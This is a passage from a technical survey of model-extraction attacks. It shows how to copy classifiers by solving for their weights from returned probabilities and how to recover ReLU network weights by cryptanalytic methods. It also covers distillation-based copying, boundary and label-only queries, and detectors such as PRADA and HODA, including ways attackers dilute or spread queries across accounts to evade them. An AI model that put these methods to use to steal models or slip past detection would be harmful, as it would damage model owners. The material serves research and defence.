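The decision boundary is the line $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5 = 0$, and the weight vector has length $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. Dividing the log-odds by this length gives distances of 0.22, 1.12 and 0.22 from the boundary for the three queried points. The same calculation works for points the attacker has not queried. At (3, 1) the log-odds are 5.5, so the distance is 2.46.

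The three query points must not lie on one line. With (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), for example, the second feature never changes, so the attacker cannot solve for $w_2$. With $d$ features, the attacker needs $d+1$ points that do not all lie in one hyperplane, and random points almost always qualify. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in a single batch.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack in 2016 on logistic regressions they had trained on various two-class datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 for the largest model, which had 112 features. Every copy gave the same labels as its target on all the inputs tested, and their probabilities differed by less than $10^{-9}$. At Google's prices then, a copy would have cost less than 10 cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so copying a model trained on millions of records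 takes no more queries than copying one with the same features trained on a few hundred.

### More classes, and a count that can be lowered

Softmax regression extends the model to $K$ classes, each with its own weights $w_i$ and constant $b_i$. The log-ratio of two probabilities is again linear in the unknowns:

$$\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_K(x)} = (w_i - w_K)\cdot x + (b_i - b_K), \qquad i = 1, \dots, K-1.$$

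For each $i$, the attacker must solve for $d$ weight differences and one difference of constants, which makes $d+1$ unknowns. Every full probability vector gives all $K-1$ log-ratios, so the same $d+1$ suitable queries work for every class and determine the whole classifier, however many classes it has. The attacker can't recover the individual weights, because adding the same vector to every $w_i$ changes no probability, but the distance formula for linear classifiers uses only their differences.

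Tramèr and colleagues instead wrote each answer as an equation for the probability itself, with the softmax denominator still in it. They concluded that the resulting system is non-linear and "has no analytic solution", so they used a standard optimiser to adjust the copy's parameters until its probabilities matched the returned ones. With a penalty on large weights, the mismatch has a single minimum, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a wrong answer.

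Their main example was a model with $5 \times 106 = 530$ parameters that assigns census records with 105 features to five classes. With 265 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 99.96 per cent of test records and 99.75 per cent of random inputs. With 530 queries, it agreed on all of both. With log-ratios, 106 queries are enough, because only $4 \times 106 = 424$ combinations of the parameters affect the probabilities and each answer supplies four independent equations. For a ten-class model of handwritten digits with 64 features, the researchers used 650 queries where 65 would have been enough. These lower counts hold only if the service returns its probabilities with enough precision. If it rounds them, extra queries help to average out the error.

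The optimiser does work on models whose log-ratios are not linear in the weights. In one-vs-rest regression, the owner trains a separate two-class model for each class and divides each model's probability by their sum. Dividing one class's result by another's cancels the sum but leaves a ratio of two logistic functions, whose logarithm is not linear in the weights. Tramèr and colleagues copied a five-class model of this kind perfectly with 530 queries. The distinction mattered in practice, because their tests indicated that Amazon used softmax regression and BigML used one-vs-rest.

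### The attack on Amazon's service

To test a commercial service without stealing anyone's model, Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own Amazon accounts and attacked them through the public interface. Copying the digits model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost about 7 cents.

Other models were harder to copy because Amazon, by default, transformed the inputs before classifying them. It sorted the values of each numeric feature into bins holding equal numbers of training records and gave each bin its own weight. To find the edges of the bins, the attackers varied one feature at a time and looked for values where the returned probability jumped. They could then transform inputs the same way and solve for the weights as before. Amazon also accepted queries with missing features and treated them as zeros, so the attackers could fill in one feature at a time and isolate its weight.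 Copying a model that predicts income from census records took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds and cost 15 cents, including the search for the bins. All the copies agreed with their targets on every input tested. The bin edges also showed how the training data was distributed.

A copied model can reveal a lot about the training data. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a softmax model that recognises 40 people from photographs of 10,304 pixels. An earlier attack could reconstruct a recognisable face by repeatedly adjusting an image to raise one person's probability, but reconstructing all 40 faces would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries and then ran the reconstruction on the copy, with visually indistinguishable results. Solving the log-ratio equations would have required only 10,305 queries to determine the model. Kernel logistic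 regression reveals training data even more directly, because it stores some of its training examples as parameters. Solving for the parameters of such a model of handwritten digits produced images that closely resembled the stored examples.

This method does not work on decision trees, which BigML offered. A tree uses a series of tests on an input's features to assign it to a leaf, and returns the same confidence value for every input that reaches that leaf. The value therefore does not show how far an input is from the edge of its region, but the attackers could use it to identify the leaf. They changed one feature until the confidence value changed, which meant the input had reached a different leaf, and in this way mapped the tree's tests one by one. Mapping a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries.

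### What a hidden layer changes

In a neural network with a hidden layer, the log-ratio still removes the softmax denominator, but the remaining logits are no longer linear in the unknown parameters. They contain products of weights from different layers, and which products appear depends on the input. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) states that numerical outputs add constraints but do not reduce recovering a deep network to ordinary linear regression.

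Tramèr and colleagues applied their optimiser anyway, to a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters trained on the five-class census data. The mismatch between copy and target can now have several local minima, and more queries make it likelier that the search ends in a good one:

| Queries | Agreement on test records | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
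| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

The last row amounts to five queries per parameter. The copy is very good, but its weights need not match the target's.

### Reading weights from the kinks

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) recovers a network's weights, up to changes that don't affect the function it computes. The attack treats the weights like a cipher's secret key, which an attacker tries to work out by choosing inputs and comparing the outputs. It uses the borders between the regions where a ReLU network is linear. At such a border, a hidden neuron switches on or off, and the slope of the output changes abruptly by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights.

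A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the steps:

$$f(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 5).$$

The attacker knows that there are two neurons but doesn't know their parameters. The first task is to find a critical point, an input at which some neuron is exactly at zero. Along the line $x_2 = 0$, the attacker finds an output of 5 with a slope of 1 at $x_1 = 0$, and an output of 9 with a slope of 7 at $x_1 = 1$. The slopes differ, so a neuron must have switched in between. The two straight lines, $5 + x_1$ and $2 + 7x_1$, meet at $x_1 = 0.5$. A query there returns 5.5, which matches both lines and indicates that there is only one kink. If the value had been different, the attacker would have split the interval and searched again.

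Next, the attacker measures the slope along each input coordinate on both sides of the critical point (0.5, 0):

| Coordinate | Slope before the kink | Slope after the kink | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | −2 | −3 |

The second neuron is on at both places, so its contribution cancels in the last column, leaving (6, −3). This is the first neuron's weights, (2, −1), multiplied by its outgoing weight, 3. The attacker cannot separate these two factors but doesn't need to, because a neuron with weights (6, −3) and outgoing weight 1 has the same effect. The neuron is at zero at the critical point, so $6 \times 0.5 - 3 \times 0 + b = 0$, which gives the constant $b = -3$.

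The attacker still has to find which way round the first neuron's signs go. Reversing them all gives $\text{ReLU}(-6x_1 + 3x_2 + 3)$, which has its kink in the same place and causes the same change of slope, but is on where the real neuron is off. After finding the second neuron's direction, (1, 1), in the same way, the attacker can move the input along (1, −1), which leaves that neuron's value unchanged. The output rises from 5.5 to 6.4 at (0.6, −0.1) and stays at 5.5 at (0.4, 0.1), so the first neuron must be on at the first point and off at the second.

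Once the attacker knows the hidden layer, they can calculate its output for any input. They can then treat the next layer as if it were the first and repeat the procedure. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling off a layer. The final layer has no ReLU after it, so the attacker can find its weights by solving a linear system.

The attack assumes access to a raw output, but applying softmax would not by itself stop it. The log-ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, which is the output of a ReLU network whose final weights are the differences between the two classes' final weights. An attacker with the full probability vector at high precision could therefore look for kinks in the log-ratios. The resulting copy would have the same logit differences as the original, and therefore the same probabilities and decision boundaries.

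### Depth and numerical error

The attack gets harder beyond the first layer. The attacker doesn't know which layer a kink comes from. To identify first-layer neurons, Carlini and colleagues measured weights at many critical points and kept the results that recurred. A first-layer neuron gives the same weight ratios wherever its kink is found, and they expected measurements from deeper neurons to disagree. On average, half the neurons feeding a deeper neuron are off at any given input, and the weights on those connections have no effect there, so the attacker has to combine partial results from several critical points of the same neuron.

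Uncorrected numerical errors also grow from one layer to the next. An error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer grew to $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could make the third unrecoverable. Carlini and colleagues corrected the errors by using the rough copy to predict where a neuron should switch, finding the exact place with further queries, and solving for its weights again. This reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$ or better.

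They extracted a network with 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 parameters, trained on MNIST, in under an hour. The copy's output differed from the target's by at most $2^{-25}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The attack took $2^{21.5}$ queries, about 3 million, which would have cost about 1,500 dollars at Google's former minimum price. That is about 30 queries per parameter, compared with five for the approximate copy of the small census network. The deepest network they extracted had three hidden layers with 40 neurons in total.

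One obstacle to extracting deeper networks was recovering the sign of each neuron's weights. In a layer with more neurons than inputs, the attacker cannot always change one neuron's value without changing others, and the fallback was to try every combination of signs, or $2^{256}$ combinations for 256 neurons. A faster method appeared in 2024, but its tests on deep networks started from weights already known up to their signs.

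The other obstacle was finding those weights. Until 2025, no attack could efficiently get past the third hidden layer, according to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), which identifies two causes. One is a shortage of independent measurements. If only two first-layer neurons are on near some input, changing that input can move the second layer in at most two independent directions. If three second-layer neurons are on, the attacker has too few independent measurements to determine the three weights that connect them to a third-layer neuron. In one of the paper's test networks, only about 6 per cent of the critical points in the fourth layer gave a unique solution. The paper's method could use at least 90 per cent of the points by combining the sets of possible solutions from different critical points of the same neuron.

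The other cause was that the earlier method mistook some deeper neurons for neurons in the current layer. It did so when measurements from a deeper neuron agreed with one another, which can happen if the same neurons in between are on at both critical points. *Navigating the Deep* adds tests to remove these false neurons.

With both corrections and a sign-recovery step that avoids trying every combination of signs, the attack extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's relative error was at most $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ on 73 per cent of the input space. This was the first complete attack whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. But the targets had just 64 hidden neurons, and the error bound does not establish functional equivalence because it excludes the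 other 27 per cent of the input space.

### What several outputs add

Most of these attacks look at a single number from each answer, even when the model returns one for every class. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, use them all. Suppose the small network above had a second output, to which the first neuron contributes with a weight of −1 instead of 3. At the same kink, the slopes of that output would change by (−2, 1), which is again a multiple of (2, −1). In general, the changes form a table with one row per output and one column per input coordinate,

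$$\Delta = c\,r^{\top},$$

where $r$ contains the neuron's incoming weights and $c$ its effect on each output. A table of this form has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. With ten outputs, the attacker gets ten measurements of the same direction from the same queries, and a standard matrix decomposition finds the direction that fits them best. Outputs on which the neuron has a strong effect automatically count for more.

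The benefit of pooling outputs depends on the precision of the target's arithmetic. Abad and colleagues tested networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. At 64-bit precision, all the methods recovered a neuron's direction almost exactly, so pooling made little difference. At 32 bits, pooling reduced the error in direction by a factor of about 18 on networks trained on MNIST, compared with using one output from the same queries. Pooling took 1,570 queries per neuron once the critical point was known, while a reconstruction of the 2020 method took about 6,200 and had five times the combined error in weights and bias.

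The attack largely failed when the target used 16-bit arithmetic. Only about 1 per cent of the attempted crossings in trained networks were usable, and even for those the median error in direction was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is a right angle. The target's own calculations round away small differences between outputs. Deployed models commonly use 16-bit arithmetic, so precision limits the attack more than the number of outputs does. The experiments also tested only the step that estimates one neuron's weights, and they used raw outputs from before softmax.

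When the neuron is in the last hidden layer, the vector $c$ also gives the ratios of its outgoing weights, which an attacker cannot get from a single output. Abad and colleagues found that the constants and signs remain ambiguous when an attacker recovers the layers one at a time from the back of the network.

### How far the assumptions reach

The attacks on numerical outputs depend on several conditions, few of which a typical image service meets. *Navigating the Deep*, like the 2020 work, assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and that the network is fully connected, uses ReLU units, computes in 64-bit arithmetic, and returns its output unaltered. Both also assume that the attacker can send any real numbers as input, including ones that no image file could contain.

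Researchers have begun to relax these assumptions one at a time. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* deals with convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker does not know. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues considered piecewise-linear activation their attack's only fundamental assumption, but a paper at the CRYPTO conference in August 2026 extends cryptanalytic extraction to non-linear activations. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) recover weights without numerical outputs, using only labels to follow the decision boundary to the places where it bends.

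An owner might instead train a network to resist the attack. TraintoDefend (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) adds a training penalty that pushes neurons in the same layer towards similar weights. This is meant to make the neurons switch at nearly the same inputs, so that the attacker measures a mixture of their weights. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within a 48-hour limit.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that the failure came from a later step. Neurons with similar weights can still switch at clearly separate inputs, and the attacker can measure each one cleanly. But the existing attack treated two measurements as coming from the same neuron if enough of their weight ratios matched, so it merged neurons that were only similar. Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that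 compares all the weights at once and also checks the constants. On six protected networks trained on MNIST, recovery of the first layer's weights, up to scale and sign, rose from 0 to 100 per cent, with a relative error of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

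## Training a copy on the returned probabilities

Attacks that solve for a network's weights need high-precision outputs and usually a known architecture, and so far they have worked only on small networks. An attacker who only wants a copy that behaves similarly can avoid these limits by sending inputs to the service and training their own network on those inputs and the returned outputs. This is distillation with someone else's model as the teacher. *CREDIT* (2026) calls it the most commonly used approach to model extraction.

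*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) showed that an attacker can copy a model without knowing its architecture, its training images or even what its classes mean. The attacker picks images from a large public collection, records the probability vector the target returns for each, and trains a standard image classifier to reproduce the vectors.

### What the copy learns from one answer

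Write $p$ for the target's probability vector on some input, $q$ for the copy's, and $u_1, \dots, u_K$ for the copy's logits. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log q_i = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i u_i + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{u_j}.$$

The second form follows from the definition of softmax and the fact that the $p_i$ sum to 1. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = q_i - p_i.$$

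Each logit of the copy therefore moves in proportion to the difference between the two models' probabilities for that class. Some papers instead minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. It differs from $L$ only by a term that depends on the target's probabilities alone, so the gradient is the same.

Suppose an untrained copy gives each class a probability of one third for the photograph with probabilities $p = (0.721, 0.265, 0.013)$. If the service returns only the label, the attacker has to use $(1, 0, 0)$ in place of $p$.

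| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient from the probability vector | −0.388 | 0.068 | 0.320 |
| Gradient from the label | −0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Each training step moves the logits in the direction opposite to their gradients. Training on the label raises the cat logit and lowers the dog and ship logits equally. Training on the probability vector also raises the cat logit, but it lowers the ship logit almost five times as much as the dog logit.

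When a copy is trained on the probability vector, the gradient reaches zero once the copy's probabilities equal the target's, with the cat logit 1 above dog and 4 above ship. If it is trained on the label instead, the gradient at those same gaps is (−0.279, 0.265, 0.013), so training keeps widening them. The gradient for a hard label doesn't reach zero at any finite gap, so the final gap depends on the copy's other training examples and on when the attacker stops training.

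To place a boundary, the copy also has to learn how fast the gap changes, which requires several answers. Suppose the gap between cat and dog is 1 for one photograph and 0.5 for an altered version one unit away. A copy that fits both values and is roughly linear along the line through them will place the boundary about one unit past the altered version. If the service had returned only labels, both answers would have been "cat", and the boundary could be anywhere past the altered version.

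Orekondy and colleagues note that, unlike in ordinary distillation, the attacker has no access to the logits and so can't soften them with a temperature. But an attacker with the full probability vector can get the same effect. Raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling to sum to 1 gives exactly the vector the target would have returned at temperature $T$. Jagielski and colleagues trained their copies this way with $T = 1.5$, which turns the photograph's vector into about (0.632, 0.324, 0.044).

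### What probabilities add at the same budget

Orekondy and colleagues attacked four image classifiers, which identified general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of diabetic eye disease. Their query images came from public collections such as ImageNet, whose classes overlapped with only 1 per cent of the bird classes and none of the disease stages. Copies trained using randomly chosen images still performed well, even when their architecture differed from the target's. The researchers also built a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for 30 dollars.

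In *HODA* (2022), Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues repeated the attack with 50,000 ImageNet queries and full probability vectors. The copy of a bird classifier with 73.7 per cent accuracy reached 59.3 per cent, and the copy of an object classifier with 77.2 per cent accuracy reached 72.2 per cent.

Jagielski and colleagues tested a much larger target, an image classifier with 193 million parameters trained on a billion Instagram images. Their attacker queried it with ImageNet photographs, hoping to train a better model than ImageNet's own labels could produce. They measured top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the copy's five most probable. With about 130,000 queries, their larger copy reached 84.8 per cent when trained on the target's probabilities and 83.5 per cent when trained on ImageNet's labels. With 1.3 million queries, the figures were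 94.3 and 93.7 per cent, about half the earlier advantage. Returning only the top five probabilities made almost no difference with either number of queries.

This experiment doesn't isolate the value of soft labels. The hard labels came from the dataset and the soft ones from a strong model, so the gain reflects both a better teacher and more detailed labels. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues made a clean comparison by training both copies on the same target's answers to the same queries. The target and both copies were ResNet-18 networks, a common image-classifier design, and the attacker queried the target with 50,000 images from a dataset other than the target's own. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then fidelity on the target's test set.

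| Target (accuracy) | Query images | Trained on vectors | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (94.4%) | CIFAR-100 | 79.9% / 81.4% | 66.9% / 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (94.4%) | Tiny ImageNet | 78.9% / 80.2% | 71.3% / 72.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (76.4%) | CIFAR-10 | 51.1% / 54.6% | 23.2% / 24.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (76.4%) | Tiny ImageNet | 60.4% / 64.9% | 32.9% / 34.6% |

Training on probabilities added 8 to 13 points to the copy's accuracy with ten classes and about 28 points with a hundred. This is roughly what we would expect if the gaps caused the improvement, because each answer contains nine gaps with ten classes and 99 with a hundred.

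Fewer queries can be enough if the images are well chosen. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the query images, and trained the copy on soft labels. With 5,000 queries, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 88.8 per cent accuracy, against 93.9 per cent for the target. Five earlier methods that train their own image generator during the attack reached between 10.7 and 13.4 per cent with the same number of queries, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The paper also reports that soft labels gave better copies than hard labels.

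An attacker can save even more queries by also training the copy on images it never sends to the target. Jagielski and colleagues did this with MixMatch, a training method that learns from unlabelled images by guessing their labels. Their attacker had all of the target's CIFAR-10 training images, without labels, and queried the target on only 250 of them. The copy reached 88.0 per cent accuracy and 88.8 per cent fidelity. Without MixMatch, accuracy was 53.4 per cent with 250 queries and 86.5 per cent with 4,000. Changing the training method therefore let an attacker with plenty of relevant images use one-sixteenth as many queries, although the service returned the same kind of output.

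### When labels are just as good

The advantage of probabilities can disappear entirely. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, gave their attacker the 50,000 images on which the target had been trained, again without labels, and let it query each image once. The copy was a ResNet-20, a smaller network than the target. Averaged over three runs, the results for undefended targets were:

| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Copy trained on vectors | Copy trained on labels |
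|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.70% | 81.44% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.23% | 47.34% | 47.01% |

Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The copies trained on vectors agreed with their targets on 83 and 49 per cent of test images.

Ullah and Khojasteh attribute this to the targets' overconfidence. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, the other nine classes together had a probability of less than a millionth. Such a vector is almost a hard label, so training on either gives nearly the same gradient, $q_i - p_i$. The CIFAR-100 target was less confident, but its median output still left only 0.006 for the other 99 classes. The targets were probably even more confident on the training images that the attacker sent.

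To check the explanation, they softened the target's probabilities by raising the softmax temperature. At a temperature of 4, the copy of the CIFAR-100 classifier gained 4.7 points of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 copy lost 1.0 point at the same temperature and 6.5 points at a temperature of 12, so the small probabilities from the CIFAR-10 target held little that the copy could use. The copy of a third target, which was trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, gained 1.6 points.

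The CIFAR-100 result matters for attackers because they can soften the stored answers themselves. At temperature 4, a probability of $10^{-8}$ beside a top probability close to 1 becomes about 0.01. An attacker who trains on full probability vectors at temperature 1 gets the undefended result of 47.34 per cent. Softening the answers first could add the extra 4.7 points, provided that the service hadn't rounded the small probabilities to zero.

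The choice of queries probably explains most of the contrast with the results of Sadeghzadeh and colleagues. When the attacker sends the target's own training images, nearly every label is correct, and 50,000 correct labels are a good training set even without the probabilities. An image from another dataset may resemble none of the target's classes, in which case its label is almost arbitrary, but the full vector still relates the image to every class. Within each study, only the form of the answer changed, but the copies and training settings differed between studies, so their absolute accuracies are not comparable. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, does not rank extraction methods across papers for this reason.

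The attacker's purpose matters too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SCME*, wanted to use a copy to craft altered images that would fool the target. They measured how often these images succeeded with three standard crafting methods. On CIFAR-10, with up to 100,000 queries, the success rates were 91.0 to 91.6 per cent for copies trained on labels and 91.2 to 91.7 per cent for copies trained on probabilities. On MNIST, with up to 20,000 queries, the rates were 63 to 78 per cent with labels and 72 to 83 per cent with probabilities.

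### A ceiling on fidelity

Even under ideal conditions, a trained copy doesn't match its target on every input. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two networks trained on identical data disagree on some inputs. Jagielski and colleagues measured this disagreement on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, assuming an attacker who knew every detail of the target's training.

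| Test inputs | Fidelity, different random choices | Fidelity, same random choices as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Images altered to fool the target | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

In the last column, the only remaining source of difference was the graphics processor, which does not always calculate in the same order. This limits how closely a trained copy can match the target, a limit that recovering the weights directly does not have. The middle row matters most to anyone who wants the target's boundaries, because it covers images with small alterations that fool a model by moving them across a boundary. The copy agrees with the target on most ordinary images but is much less reliable on these altered ones.

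### Choosing queries near a boundary

One response is to spend the queries where the copy is likely to be wrong. Active learning is the general name for letting a learner choose which examples to have labelled, and margin sampling is among its simplest forms. As *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines it, the learner computes

$$p_{(1)}(x) - p_{(2)}(x),$$

the difference between the highest and second-highest probabilities, for every unlabelled example and asks about those with the smallest values. An attacker can't see the target's probabilities before paying for them, so they use the copy's instead. They train a first copy on a few answers, compute its margins on a pool of images, send the images with the smallest margins, and retrain with the new answers.

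This margin is the difference between the top two probabilities, while the top-two logit gap depends on their ratio, so the two measures can rank images differently. Suppose a ten-class model gives one image top probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, and another image 0.20 and 0.10. The first image has the larger margin (0.20 versus 0.10) but the smaller logit gap (0.51 versus 0.69). Margin sampling would choose the second image, although the first needs a smaller change in its logits to reach a tie.

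Querying near the boundary helps most when the service returns only labels. If the copy already predicts "cat" correctly and with confidence, training it on the label "cat" changes almost nothing. On a line with a single boundary, an attacker who always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval can find the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length in ten label queries. Random queries would take on the order of a thousand. *ALDEN* (2026) credits Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) with one of the first theoretical analyses, which showed that querying uncertain points can sharply reduce the number of queries needed to learn linear two-class models and decision trees. When the service returns probabilities, answers far from the boundary also help locate it. Two such answers are enough for a logistic model on a line, so boundary queries and soft labels can partly substitute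 for each other.

Attackers without a suitable pool can generate their own queries. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) describes an early attack by Papernot and colleagues that does this. The attacker starts with a small set of images, gets the target's labels for them and trains a first copy. They then make an altered version of each image that raises the copy's loss for the target's label, which moves the image closer to where the copy changes its prediction. The target labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the copy on the enlarged set. Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 51,200 after nine rounds.

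SCME, the method of Liu and colleagues, begins with no images at all. A generator network produces artificial ones, and the attacker blends them in random pairs,

$$\hat x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random weight between 0 and 1. A blend of an image from one class and an image from another should often land between the two classes. To check whether it does, Liu and colleagues add up the target's margins over all the queries and call the sum the boundary value:

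$$\text{BV} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( p_{(1)}(x_n) - p_{(2)}(x_n) \Big).$$

The boundary value is used to evaluate queries afterwards, not to select them. For 10,000 generated images sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier, blending lowered the boundary value from 9,470 to 8,717. A rival method that also had an augmentation step scored 9,011.

Dividing these sums by the number of images gives the average margin, which fell from 0.95 to 0.87. If two classes shared all the probability, a margin of 0.87 would mean probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06. The cat photograph has a margin of 0.46, so by this measure it is nearer to a boundary than the average SCME query. Some of the blended images may lie very close to a boundary, but most of them can't have small margins when the average is that high.

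### When random queries do as well or better

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that natural images chosen without regard to the boundary produced much more accurate copies than synthetic boundary queries. They ran Papernot's attack and an improved version of it with 50,000 queries, as many as the Knockoff attacks used. With full probability vectors, the better of the two produced a CIFAR-10 copy with 43.3 per cent accuracy, compared with about 79 per cent for the Knockoff attacks. On CIFAR-100 it reached 18.8 per cent, while the Knockoff attacks reached 51 and 60 per cent.

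*D-ADD* (2025) says accuracy is this low because these attacks aim to approximate the target's boundaries, not to perform its task. Fidelity should then have fallen less than accuracy, but it was only 43.6 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues didn't measure fidelity close to the boundaries, where the attack might do better. Their comparison also changes two things at once. The synthetic queries are closer to a boundary than 50,000 separate photographs, but they are also less varied, because they all descend from a limited number of starting images.

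A fairer test of margin sampling against random sampling draws both sets of queries from the same pool. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) did this for ordinary active learning, not model extraction. At a quarter of the labelling budget, margin sampling reached 54.8 per cent accuracy and random sampling 53.9 per cent. At the full budget, they reached 63.4 and 61.9 per cent. Margin sampling needed only about three quarters of the budget to match random sampling's final accuracy, a useful but modest saving. A variant that also spread its choices over different groups of examples did best, with 64.3 per cent.

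Ullah and Khojasteh's test of a defence similarly suggests that answers near the boundary contributed little to the copy's accuracy. The defence already distorted every probability vector, and they distorted some answers much more heavily, which lowered the target's accuracy by about 6 points. The copy's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 29.95 to 29.15 per cent when they chose the inputs with the smallest gaps, and to 25.9 per cent when they chose inputs at random.

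With a pool of unrelated images, a small margin is also ambiguous, because the image may lie between two classes or resemble none of them. For this reason, the adaptive version of Orekondy and colleagues' attack does the opposite of margin sampling. It learns which kinds of image to send, and one of its rewards is higher when the target's margin is larger, since a confident answer suggests that the image resembles the training data. A second reward favours a variety of classes, and a third favours images on which the copy still disagrees with the target. This strategy improved on random choice only in some settings. *DivQAT* (2025) still describes Knockoff Nets as outperforming other leading attacks despite its simplicity.

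Boundary queries are most useful to an attacker who receives only labels, already has relevant images, and wants the copy to match the original model near the boundary. An attacker who receives probabilities and wants an accurate copy does better starting with varied, natural images.

### Queries that give the attacker away

Choosing unusual inputs also makes an attack easier to detect, because the model's owner can inspect the queries. PRADA, an early detector, measures how far each new query is from the user's earlier ones and raises an alarm if the distances don't follow the expected bell-shaped distribution. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested it on the CIFAR-10 target with 500 queries per user. It caught 97 and 94 per cent of the two attacks that build synthetic boundary queries, but less than 5 per cent of either Knockoff attack. The synthetic queries leave a detectable pattern because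 they are small alterations of the same few images, whereas the Knockoff attacks use separate photographs.

HODA, their own detector, instead measures how hard a user's queries are to classify. The owner saves snapshots of the target during training, for example 11 over 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Every snapshot classifies each incoming query, and the query's hardness is the point in training after which the predicted label no longer changes. The detector keeps a histogram of hardness for each user and compares it with that of normal images. It flags the user if the two differ by more than the largest difference seen among samples of normal images.

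After 100 queries, HODA with 11 snapshots detected every simulated attacker, whether they used synthetic queries or Knockoff images, and wrongly flagged 0.02 per cent of normal users. With 50 queries, it detected at least 99.7 per cent of attackers on CIFAR-10 and 89 per cent on CIFAR-100. An attack that needs 50,000 queries could therefore be stopped soon after it began.

HODA flags users who send too few easy images. It doesn't detect closeness to a boundary directly, and photographs from another dataset are hard for the target model whether or not they lie near one. But in a map of the CIFAR-10 test images, most of the hard ones lay at the edges of the class clusters. HODA would therefore probably also flag an attacker who picked only boundary cases from a pool of normal images, though Sadeghzadeh and colleagues didn't test this.

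The tests of HODA included attackers who hid their queries among normal ones. When nine out of ten queries were normal images, HODA no longer reliably caught the Knockoff attacks on CIFAR-10, even over sequences of 4,000 queries. The simulated attacker needed ten times as many queries to collect the same training data, because it had only 1,000 normal images and had to keep repeating them.

An attacker with many normal images has less need to disguise their queries. Ullah and Khojasteh point out that detectors of unusual inputs are useless against queries from the target's own distribution. In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also consider malicious queries hard to identify in practice. HODA also assumes that all of an attacker's queries come from one account, but attackers can spread them over many. Attackers used about 24,000 accounts in a campaign to distil Anthropic's Claude language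 models.

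## Finding boundaries when only labels are returned

The most obvious way to make a model harder to copy is to stop returning probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues tested this defence because their most successful attacks all relied on confidence values. With two classes, a label gives the caller at most one bit of information. But the label changes exactly at the decision boundary, so a caller who can choose the inputs can still find the boundary and measure the distance to it, though this takes more queries.

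### Measuring a distance with labels

The attacker starts with two inputs that receive different labels and runs a binary search along the line between them. If the inputs are a distance $\ell$ apart, the search takes about $\log_2(\ell/\varepsilon)$ queries to find a boundary point to within $\varepsilon$.

The linear classifier from the earlier example has logits of 4 for cat, $3 + 0.5a$ for dog and $3.2a + 2.4b$ for ship. Suppose the attacker has the cat photograph at (0, 0) and a ship image at (3, 0). The classifier labels the midpoint, (1.5, 0), as ship and the next two queries, at (0.75, 0) and (1.125, 0), as cat. After 12 queries, the attacker has located the label change, at (1.25, 0), to within 0.001.

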